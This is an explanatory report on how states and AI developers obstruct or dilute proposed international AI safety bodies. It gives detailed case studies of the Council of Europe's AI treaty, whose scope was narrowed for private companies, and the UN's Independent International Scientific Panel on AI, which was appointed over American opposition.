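# How governments and AI developers block or weaken proposed international AI safety institutions

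## What has been proposed, and what counts as blocking or weakening it

International AI safety institutions are bodies through which several states jointly assess, test, set standards for or oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few have started work, but most exist only as proposals, which governments, scientists and developers (the companies that train frontier AI systems) have put forward since 2023. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, have asked for something similar, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International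 AI Watchdog*.

The case for international action starts from the fact that an AI system can cause harm outside the country that built it. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), eleven authors including staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, drew up an early list of possible international bodies in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They point out that people anywhere could use a capable model to design dangerous chemicals or attack infrastructure abroad. One state's rules may fail even inside that state, because customers can reach AI products across borders. Companies can also move, and Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that they tend to look for the more permissive jurisdiction.

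Competition adds a second difficulty. A developer that spends months on safety tests while its rivals skip them reaches the market late, and a state that limits its developers when others don't may lose ground. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over Chinese models at around seven months. If that is right, an American pause of the same length would use up the lead. A common rule spreads the burden, provided each side can see that the others obey it. Guterres was referring to this problem when he warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026).

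### Four kinds of body

The proposals differ mainly in how far they reach into states and companies.

A scientific panel has the narrowest remit of the proposed institutions. It reviews evidence and reports on it, as does the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released its first thematic brief in September 2026. A panel needs hardly any legal authority, but it does need money for a secretariat, experts whom states may nominate but not instruct, and data from developers about systems on which outsiders have published little. Ho and colleagues compare the task with that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose most recent assessment at the time was written by 234 scientists from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison in 2023, and a thin literature leaves political interests more room to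 shape the findings.

A testing network links AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models (some have since been renamed, including Britain's, now the AI Security Institute). The existing example is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), which compares fifteen AI governance bodies and texts, classes the network as American-led and open to states that share certain values. Such a network needs member states to provide skilled staff and computing power and to share results. It also needs developers to provide their models, preferably before release and with deeper access than paying customers get. Companies have commercial reasons to withhold this access, since it can help a rival imitate a model. Where no law requires developers to open their models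 to testers, the network depends on their voluntary cooperation.

A standard-setter writes common rules, for instance on the tests a model must pass before release, and helps national regulators apply them. The Advanced AI Governance Organization that Ho and colleagues proposed would do this. Its standards would bind nobody until states wrote them into their own law, so it would depend more on the states' legal authority than on its own. It would also need money to support regulators that lack expertise. Developers would have to supply technical knowledge quickly, because negotiated standards tend to take years and the models change within months. States could encourage others to take part by refusing AI imports from countries without certification, much as they close their airspace to flights from countries that the International Civil Aviation Organization has not certified. Guterres's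 requests in November 2026 included a lighter version of common standards, with comparable assessments and shared terminology, as WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported.

The most far-reaching proposals are for an agency with verification powers, meaning that outsiders could check whether a state or company does what it has promised. The leaders of Norway and Finland launched the most prominent current proposal in September 2026. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland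 propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Governments still have to negotiate the thresholds and the testing regime, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

An agency of this kind would need a steady budget, legal authority for its inspectors under a treaty, and information about chips, data centres and training runs that states and developers normally keep secret. Researchers have worked out parts of this in detail. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys eight proposed agreements with concrete measures for verification or enforcement, one of which lists up to a hundred policies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a technical body, with staff from certain member countries, that would do the checking. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of controls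 on AI chips, concludes that the leading international proposals depend on techniques that are not yet good enough, including chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run kept to the rules. A government that doubts whether anyone could verify an AI treaty therefore has technical grounds for its doubt.

Verification can also be more or less intrusive. States can report on themselves, a body can review whether their regulations meet the standard, or inspectors can visit large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder with each step, because states fear that rivals will cheat undetected and that inspectors will steal their secrets. Finke argues that states can overcome this reluctance if they believe strongly enough in the danger, as they did when they accepted nuclear inspections they might otherwise have thought too costly or an intrusion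 on their sovereignty. He assumes, though nobody has yet shown, that governments willing to negotiate limits on AI would see its risks in the same way.

### Obstruction and dilution

Obstruction prevents an international body from being created or from starting work. Dilution lets a body exist but limits its scope, powers, information, funding or membership. A state can do either in negotiations, or from outside them by promoting a rival forum, which is a separate body or coalition that it backs instead of, or alongside, the one it dislikes.

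"Blocking" and "weakening" here refer to what happens to the proposed institution, whatever the motive. A government may block an agency because it sincerely expects the agency to leak military secrets. An institution can also be intended to be weak from the start. Dimitrov (2020) describes environmental forums "deliberately designed not to deliver", but showing such intent requires evidence about the particular case.

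Some proposals fail even though no one opposes them. Chesterman, who had been principal researcher for the UN's AI advisory body, writes that when the UN took up the matter in 2024 there was "no appetite and even less money" for ambitious new architecture. General indifference does not count as blocking or weakening a proposal, although the outcome may look the same.

### How states adopt a text and what binds them

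If a hundred states negotiate a treaty on model testing under a consensus rule, any one of them can block the text by objecting, and if none objects, it passes without a vote. Under simple majority voting, fifty-one states can adopt the text against the wishes of the other forty-nine, though many bodies require a two-thirds majority on important matters. States that lose the vote can generally still decline to join the treaty, and it binds only those that do join.

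Consensus therefore lets the most reluctant state influence the wording. Majority voting can preserve strong wording, but that state may then stay out. In frontier AI, losing that state may be worse than weakening the wording, because a small number of companies make the important decisions and their home governments are the ones with direct power over them. Rules can limit how much a single objector weakens a text. In the IPCC, for example, government representatives go through key documents line by line with the scientists, but their amendments must be consistent with the underlying scientific report.

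A treaty can also let each state choose whether to accept some of its duties. An opt-in duty, such as admitting inspectors, binds only the states that choose it, while an opt-out duty binds every member that does not decline it. A reservation has a similar effect. When a state joins, it declares that a provision will not apply to it or will apply in modified form.

*Treaty Options* (Galbraith, 2013) examined how states behave and found that framing a treaty duty as an opt-in or an opt-out has a powerful effect. A rational choice model does not predict this, because both options leave a state formally free to choose, and a government weighing only costs and benefits should end up with the same duties under either. Climate Home News' *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations* quotes Galbraith's conclusion that "choice of form matters, and matters enormously". If governments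 tend to stay with the treaty's default, changing an inspection duty from an opt-out to an opt-in could remove most of its force, even though the change looks like a drafting detail.

### Where a body can lose strength

Guey and colleagues score each body from 0 to 5. It earns a point for having each of these: a published founding document, a permanent office, money of its own, a set way of taking decisions, and a clear list of members. The network of AI safety institutes gets three. These are useful things to look for, but a high score is no sign of power. The AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy countries, get four, and they give nobody the right to inspect anything. Negotiators can weaken a body at more points than the score covers:

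| Point | What it settles | How a change can weaken the body |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The body's job | "Assess risks" becomes "exchange views" |
| Scope | Which systems, uses and companies the rules cover | A high threshold leaves most dangerous models outside |
| Decision rule | How members adopt texts and findings | One member gains the power to stop a report |
| Membership | Who takes part | States that host major developers stay out |
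| Budget | Money and staff | Voluntary contributions replace fixed ones, and a large donor can stop paying |
| Access to information | What states and developers must disclose | Developers choose what to show |
| Enforcement | What follows a breach | A private letter replaces a public finding or a penalty |
| Ratification | How many states must formally accept a treaty before it takes effect | A high number, or a list of states that must all accept, lets a few delay it |

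Some of these choices involve trade-offs. Broad membership gives a body legitimacy but slows it down, while a small group of like-minded states decides faster but may find it harder to enlist others later. Scope is a particular problem in AI because Ho and colleagues observed that models at the frontier one year were outdated and widely available the next. A treaty that covers a fixed list of models can therefore become less effective without anyone having asked for a change. This results from poor design or bad luck, so it does not count as dilution.

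### Telling dilution from compromise

Negotiation changes nearly every treaty's first draft, so a weaker final text proves little. It is better to compare a proposed institution with ordinary international agreements than with an ideal institution. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, reports that the average international agreement includes a right to withdraw and does not call for creating an intergovernmental body. Provisions that let states withdraw or adjust their commitments can even protect a demanding treaty. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argues that states without a lawful way to adjust their commitments are more likely to break them when the burdens of compliance turn out to outweigh the benefits.

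Finke works through such a route for an agreement that caps the computing power used in training. He suggests that members should be able to leave on four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre to date took to build. A member could then respond before a country outside the agreement had built enough capacity to catch up. That notice period is shorter than most in a sample of 86 international agreements, but it is based on the agreement's purpose.

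Four questions help to separate dilution from ordinary compromise and from principled disagreement:

1. What did the original proposal contain?
2. Who asked for the change?
3. What reason did they give, and does it account for the whole of the change?
4. Can the body still do its stated job?

A change is dilution if a participant asked for it and it leaves the body unable to do its job. If the body can still do its job, the change is ordinary compromise, even if supporters of the first draft regret it. Principled disagreement is an open objection to the job itself, or to the proposed way of doing it, by someone whose requests match the objection. For example, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, shares the September 2026 call's aim of protecting society but disputes its method. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter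 KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, and he wanted governments to enforce existing laws against them instead.

The categories can overlap. An actor may dilute a body by pressing a sincere principle so far that the body can no longer function. The test also has to be applied to particular amendments rather than general statements of support, since technology companies, as Chesterman remarks, have increasingly accepted regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals in practice. Where drafts and minutes stay secret, there may be no reliable way to tell who asked for a change.

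In a hypothetical case, forty states draft a treaty for a Model Testing Agency, whose stated job is to test every frontier model before release. The draft lets inspectors take copies of models to their own laboratory. State A, home to the two largest developers, fears theft and asks that inspectors work on the developers' machines instead. The other states agree. The change slows testing, but it counts as compromise because the agency can still examine every model.

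State A then asks that developers be allowed to choose which models to submit, again citing theft. On-site testing has already dealt with that risk, so theft does not explain the request. In the agency's first year, developers release ten frontier models and submit four. The agency cannot do the job in its charter, and State A has diluted it, regardless of what State A's officials privately believe.

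State B thinks national regulators should do all the testing. It says so and declines to join, and the other thirty-nine states go ahead, so this counts as principled disagreement. The same opinion would have led to obstruction if the negotiators had worked under a consensus rule and State B had used its objection to stop the treaty.

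## The Council of Europe's AI treaty and the exemption for private companies

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states. It is separate from the European Union (EU), although all 27 EU countries belong to it, and states outside Europe can join its treaties. Between 2022 and 2024 it produced the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The treaty covers AI in general rather than frontier AI, and it gives nobody the right to inspect a model. Its international body is a Conference of the Parties, where the states that have joined review how they are carrying out their duties. The negotiators still had to settle whether an international duty should reach private companies, a question that negotiators of any stronger institution would also face.

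### From a broad draft to a deadlock

The negotiating committee first met in April 2022. In June its chair proposed the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which covered activities throughout the life of AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors" and excluded only national defence. The draft also listed practices to ban, including some forms of social scoring and public authorities' use of biometric systems to infer people's emotions.

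The talks then moved slowly. The EU was still writing its own AI Act and did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. According to Hoxtell (2025), European Commission officials deliberately held up the talks until EU governments gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022. Serious bargaining began only in spring 2023. Hoxtell's study, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, written for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, relies largely on interviews for the parties' motives.

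By then the text was already weaker. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January, kept the phrase about public and private actors but put public authorities in a separate chapter. For essential services such as health, housing and employment, states were to ensure respect for human rights only as far as existing law already required this of the actors concerned. The draft no longer had a separate article on banned practices. The chair prepared both drafts, and neither shows who asked for the changes.

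The United States took part as an observer. Hoxtell reports that American officials said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf, but not for the private sector at large. Their reason was that they had no legislation to support a broader commitment. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order on the subject applied mostly to federal agencies. They did want a treaty in which democracies agreed on how governments should and should not use AI, partly because of the rivalry with China.

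The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and Britain, wanted the treaty's duties concerning private companies to be opt-in. The EU offered an opt-out, so that the treaty would cover companies by default. A government unwilling to regulate its companies could have joined under either model, but the opt-out would have made it announce an exemption from a human rights treaty. Hoxtell thinks the eventual solution appealed to the United States because it avoided this embarrassment.

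The draft treaty that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December 2023 still contained three options for its scope. Option A covered every AI activity that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever carried it out. Option B covered public authorities and entities acting for them, and asked states to take "appropriate steps" about private entities. Option C had the same broad scope as Option A, but a later chapter would have let states address risks from private entities "progressively".

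The committee could not choose between them at its meeting of 23–26 January 2024. According to the law firm Akin's briefing *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. It was then largely up to the United States and the EU to resolve the dispute before the last scheduled meeting, in March. They did, and the Committee of Ministers, the Council's executive body, adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024.

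### What changed in Article 3

Article 3 sets the final treaty's scope (Council of Europe, 2024). The table compares Article 3 and the related rule on bans with the June 2022 draft.

| Subject | First draft, June 2022 | Final text, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | Full duties, with some extra ones for the public sector | Full duties, which extend to companies acting on a public body's behalf |
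| Other private companies | Full duties | States must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose |
| What a state may declare about companies | The scope article offers no choice | Either that it will apply the treaty's main chapters to them or that it will take "other appropriate measures"; it can change its declaration at any time |
| National security | Inside the treaty, though states could restrict certain individual rights where necessary and proportionate | A state need not apply the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests |
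| National defence | Outside | Outside |
| Research and development | Inside | Outside until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Banned practices | A list | No list; each state assesses whether it needs bans |

Hoxtell calls the result a victory for the opt-in, which is broadly right, though the final clause requires somewhat more than a pure opt-in would. A state cannot declare that it will do nothing about private companies. It has a general duty to address the risks they create, and it must declare how it will do so and later report on this to the Conference of the Parties. The Commission had argued successfully for making the declaration compulsory.

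States still have considerable freedom in how they meet this duty. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) lists existing laws, non-binding guidance and industry agreements that facilitate self-regulation among the measures states can use to carry out their obligations. A state might therefore satisfy the clause without passing any new rule for companies. States can also amend their declarations. The drafters expected states with weaker arrangements to move towards fuller coverage over time, but Article 3 does not stop a state that has promised full coverage from switching to "other appropriate measures".

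Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants. The 2022 draft would have required every state in the treaty to apply the same principles to the software whether a ministry or a supermarket used it. Under the final text, the principles apply in full when the firm ranks applicants on a ministry's behalf, but when it does so for a supermarket, they apply in full only if the state has chosen that option. If the firm does the work for an intelligence service, the state may not have to apply the treaty at all. *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* notes that the national security exclusion applies whatever type of entity carries out the activity.

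The wording on national security also loosened late in the talks. Most of the options in the December 2023 draft exempted states' security activities only "if" they complied with international law, and referred to "essential" security interests. The final text drops "essential" and replaces the condition with an "understanding" that such activities are lawful. This makes it easier for a government to claim the exemption first and address legality later.

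American officials, who had wanted a narrower scope for companies, wanted the treaty to cover national security. According to Hoxtell, they reasoned that governments that disrespect human rights could then join only by accepting limits on their security services, and that governments that respect human rights should not exempt themselves. EU governments had insisted during the AI Act negotiations that security must stay outside EU rules, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The United States eventually gave way. The EU was therefore responsible for one of the two largest gaps in the text, even though it had defended the wider scope for companies.

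The research clause may matter almost as much for frontier AI as the other clauses. The treaty doesn't cover a developer's work on a model before release, which is research on a system "not yet made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with rights. Government officials resisted firmer rules on research because they feared stifling innovation, and Hoxtell found this dispute minor compared with the other two.

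### How states without a vote got their way

Of the five governments that threatened not to sign, only Britain was a member of the Council of Europe. The other four were observers, so the group had one vote between them. The Commission negotiated for 27 of the 46 voting members. Akin describes all five governments as observers, but the explanatory report does not list Britain as one.

The objectors had leverage because the EU wanted countries outside Europe to join the treaty. The EU's AI Act would already bind companies in Europe whatever the treaty said, so a strict treaty confined to Europe would have added little. A looser one signed by the United States, Japan and Canada could carry some European principles abroad. Germany, France, Spain and at least five other EU states, along with the Commission, held that broad participation mattered more than an ambitious text with few signatories.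 The Commission still fought for the treaty to cover companies by default, but it had more to lose if the United States left than if the clause was weakened.

The United States could therefore use the threat to stay out of the treaty much as a member state uses an objection under a consensus rule. The threat was credible because American negotiators could point out that Congress had passed no general AI law.

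That constraint explains why the United States could not promise to regulate its own companies, but it does not fully explain why the default had to change for every other country. In a letter to Secretary of State Antony Blinken, campaigners wrote that if the treaty conflicted with American law, Washington should take an exception for itself rather than "ask every other nation at the table to sacrifice safeguards". The EU's opt-out would have allowed roughly what they proposed. By the test for dilution used above, the American request went further than its stated reason required. The treaty aims to make AI activities "fully consistent" with human rights. It can still do this for public bodies, but the American request left it unable to guarantee the same for private companies.

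Civil society groups were also observers, but they could not use a refusal to sign as leverage. According to the explanatory report, 68 civil society and industry representatives took part. They could attend plenary meetings and comment on drafts, but the governments kept them out of the smaller group that wrote the text. Officials told Hoxtell that a states-only group would work faster and let governments speak candidly, since positions had been leaking. The drafting group's documents were also confidential, so the organisations could not consult their own members about them. Hoxtell thinks the exclusion went against the committee's terms of reference, which called for meaningful participation by civil society.

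The closed drafting process directly affected the clause on companies. Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic parliamentarian who followed the talks for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, was also shut out of the drafting group. She writes in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the group settled the final compromises, particularly those on scope, at the last stage, and that the plenary received them "with no time for meaningful analysis and debate". Government officials maintain that campaigners still influenced their positions, and campaigners did win a requirement for states to assess AI's impact on human rights.

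Companies had the same formal status but fewer grounds for complaint. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among those that took part, but Hoxtell found that the private sector gave little input, having realised early that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for it. Company attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft, and their governments were already arguing for the outcome the companies preferred.

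### The case against the compromise and the case for it

The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, had to give an opinion before the treaty was adopted. Ævarsdóttir called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" in her report and argued that it conflicted with an established principle of European human rights law that states must protect people from abuses by private actors as well as by officials. She also objected that nobody could predict what the treaty would require if each state defined its own obligations. The Assembly adopted the opinion unanimously, according to PACE, its press service. It asked the ministers to allow security exemptions only where necessary and lawful, and to delete the separate exclusion for defence. The final Article 3 contains neither change.

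The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, made a similar complaint on 11 March 2024, days before the text was final. Ævarsdóttir's report quotes its view that restricting the treaty to public authorities "would contradict the overall policy objective". The watchdog also expected such general provisions to lead states to apply the treaty differently, and it regretted that the treaty prohibited nothing outright. Its staff had sat in the Commission's delegation, so the criticism came from the EU's own side. When the talks ended, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, said it was disappointed that the text did not fully cover the private sector, where it believed the systems with the greatest impact were in use.

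Thomas Schneider, the Swiss official who chaired the negotiations, defended the treaty by arguing that AI rules had to be "binding yet flexible" so that states could adapt them to their own law. The best precedent is the Council's convention on cybercrime, which countries well beyond Europe have joined. It has lasted for more than two decades, in Hoxtell's view because its drafters based it on principles rather than particular technologies. Flexibility also attracts governments with little experience of regulating AI. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, especially welcomed being free to adapt the measures to national institutions, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

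The Assembly accepted part of this argument. It welcomed the treaty despite its objections and hoped that reporting duties and peer pressure would bring more companies within its scope. But the cybercrime comparison only supports a text built on general principles, which could still apply to companies. Defenders of the exemption must also show that the United States and its allies would have stayed away without it, and that their membership was worth more than the lost coverage. The threats of January 2024 make the first claim plausible, while the second depends on whether those states actually join.

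### Who has signed and who has ratified

The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed that day. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025 and Uruguay that September. Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the total to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The signatories include all the G7 countries, with France, Germany and Italy taking part through the EU, according to a Council of Europe leaflet. China, India and Russia did not take part in the negotiations.

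Signing does not make a state a party, however, and only the EU had ratified the treaty by late October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as reported in European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Since the EU is not a member, four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states. Until then, there is no Conference of the Parties to apply the peer pressure the Assembly was counting on.

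Three signatories have declared what they will do about private companies. Norway said when it signed that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them in full. The EU made the same commitment when it ratified and will carry it out through the AI Act, so its companies face no evident new burden. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did not specify them. The other eighteen can wait until they ratify, and the register shows no declaration yet from any of them, including the five governments that fought to have this choice.

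None of the five objectors has ratified the treaty either. Hoxtell considered American ratification "highly unlikely" under President Trump, who has also rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. The EU therefore accepted a weaker clause to secure American membership and has received only a signature. The bargain was not necessarily a mistake, since two years is a short time in which to judge a treaty, and Norway, Iceland and Switzerland, which were not among the objectors, have not ratified either. But the concession is part of Article 3 for every state that joins, even if the United States never does. The Conference of the Parties could propose an amendment to remove it, but cannot meet until the treaty is in force.

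## The UN scientific panel on AI: created despite American opposition

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts who review AI research for the United Nations. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created it by resolution in August 2025. Unlike the Council of Europe's treaty, a resolution needs no ratification, so the panel could start work without the consent of every government. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI policy.

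### From an advisory body to a resolution

Both ideas came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts Guterres had asked for advice. Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that the body spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that they needed a scientific basis. In its September 2024 report, it called for an expert group modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). It also wanted a regular policy dialogue that would use the experts' findings and work towards a multilateral framework for AI, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

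Later that month, governments promised both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, but left the details to further talks, which Spain and Costa Rica led as co-facilitators. The timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* starts with a consultation on 17 January 2025. Delegates went through the first full draft, known as the zero draft, five times before the co-facilitators revised it.

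### How the drafts changed

Early plans gave the panel more to do. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (28 February 2025) described a body that would watch for new developments, issue early warnings and start research on gaps in countries' AI capacity. The paper cautioned that these points, collected in consultations, were not necessarily proposals for the text.

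The zero draft of 19 March proposed a two-tier panel, with 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General to direct the work and 40 advisers elected by the Assembly to contribute to it, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary by the civil society project CADE. The draft's mandate, quoted in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), covered AI's capabilities as well as its opportunities, risks and impacts.

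CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* reports that by 15 May a single panel of 40 had replaced the two tiers. A committee would appoint the panel's members, and states would discuss its work twice a year in a new "Plenary on AI". Three weeks later the co-facilitators removed the committee and the Plenary and added a requirement that the panel's report be "non-prescriptive" (CADE, *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*).

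The table compares the main points of the June draft, the July draft and the adopted resolution. The United Nations published the drafts as *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), and the UN General Assembly (2025) adopted the resolution under the same title.

| Subject | February to May 2025 | June and July 2025 | Final text, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
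| Task | At first, regular assessments, early warnings and some new research; by May, assessments of existing research | One annual summary of existing research, plus thematic briefs | As in July |
| Advice on policy | "Policy-relevant" summary (May) | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | As in July |
| Military uses | No express exclusion in the February paper | Outside the resolution (late June), then outside all work of the panel and the Dialogue (July) | As in July |
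| Choice of members | Two tiers (March), then a committee with half its members elected by states (May) | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names and the Assembly appoints them; the July draft omits nominations by states | The same procedure, with "due consideration" for states' nominations |
| Conflicts of interest | Selection for impartiality (February) | Voluntary disclosure, then compulsory | Compulsory disclosure |
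| Money and staff | A secretariat within the UN | Support "within existing resources", plus voluntary contributions | As in July |
| Later talks on AI governance | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt (May) | A chapter in a wider review, then a separate resolution, then a negotiated declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |

The restriction to existing research may matter most for frontier AI. If a developer reports that its new model rarely disobeys instructions, the panel can compare this claim with other published studies, but it has no right under the resolution to examine the model and no laboratory in which to repeat the test. If nobody else has studied the model, the panel can do little more than point out the lack of independent evidence.

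The military exclusion goes back to the Compact, whose commitments the resolution's second revision describes as applying "in the non-military domain". The third revision stated explicitly that the resolution itself applies only to that domain, and the fourth extended the limit to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. Military and non-military uses are hard to separate in practice, because a model that finds security flaws is useful to both criminals and armies. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, told the Assembly in June 2026 that its first report left out military applications but covered cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists.

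Some of the changes strengthened the panel. Candidates must now disclose their conflicts of interest, UN employees cannot serve, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Unlike the IPCC's rules, the resolution also gives governments no power to approve or amend the panel's findings. They can only comment when the co-chairs brief the Assembly, up to twice a year.

### Who asked for the changes

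The public record shows how the text changed but rarely who wanted the changes. In a 4 June letter to delegations (United Nations, 2025), the co-facilitators attributed the second revision to member states' edits and to their own "bridging proposals". The final draft has no national sponsor because the Assembly's president submitted it, according to the UN General Assembly's library record.

When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the EU said it had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 mostly developing countries, said it had shown "considerable flexibility" without giving up its demands for capacity-building and a real part in AI governance. Both statements appear in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. CSIS found that many Western states wanted an independent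 process led by experts, while many developing countries stressed sovereignty and the right of states to shape the panel. This disagreement could explain why nominations by states disappeared in July and returned in August, but it doesn't show who made either change.

Outside organisations also tried to influence the text. The International Chamber of Commerce (2025) proposed edits to the zero draft, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (2025), which represents technology companies, asked for terms giving the two bodies as much flexibility as possible. Neither submission is evidence that negotiators acted on it. The digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital, in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), credited the first revision with important improvements, but after the second it had serious concerns about whether the bodies would be transparent and effective.

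None of these documents attributes a change to the United States. The ban on prescribing policy suits a government that wants no UN rules on AI, but it also suits governments that want a panel free of politics. India and Switzerland both publicly defended the ban in 2026.

### From consensus to a recorded vote

The General Assembly adopted the AI resolution, 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a recorded vote on a separate text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. It could have done the same with the AI resolution. The UN's summary of the meeting mentions no American statement on AI.

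The United States made its opposition explicit a month later. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council on 24 September that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". The United States stayed away from the launch of the Dialogue the next day, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

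Secretary-General Guterres still had to nominate 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates. When Guterres's list reached the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The other 72 member states did not vote.

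The American delegation objected to the panel's mandate and to how the UN had chosen its members. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technology.

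The American objection describes the panel and the Dialogue poorly. The panel may not prescribe policy, the United Nations states that the Dialogue has no regulatory or enforcement role, and the United States had let the same mandate pass less than six months earlier. The objection is stronger as a concern about where the process could lead. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue are due to seek agreement among governments on priorities for international AI governance, which gives a government that wants no such governance a reason to object early.

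Lauren Lovelace of the US mission complained of a "non-transparent" selection process. The UN held an open call with published criteria, but governments had less insight into how it narrowed more than 2,600 candidates to 40, and they could only vote on the complete list. The committee in the May draft would have given them more influence over individual choices. Lovelace also warned against handing authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel includes two Chinese experts, but it also includes two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and no country can have more than two.

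Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to one member, the Russian AI policy expert Andrei Neznamov. Its representative said Neznamov's close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, created a potential conflict of interest. Because there was a single vote on the whole list, Ukraine could not reject him without also rejecting the other 39 members. The resolution requires members to disclose such interests but does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. The UN's account of the meeting gives no reason for the votes of Paraguay and Tunisia.

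Because the Assembly could appoint the panel's members by vote, the American objection only put the country's disagreement on record. Under a consensus rule, the objection would have stopped the appointments and left the panel without members.

### What the United States achieved after losing

The vote changed neither the mandate nor the membership. The United States couldn't withdraw the American members, because they serve in a personal capacity. It also couldn't threaten to refuse to sign a treaty, as it had in the Council of Europe talks, because the panel isn't based on one.

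The United States has since taken only a limited part in the process. It was not among the more than thirty delegations that spoke when the co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June 2026, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). It sent working-level officials to the first Dialogue in July, where Katie Strickland, an adviser at the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

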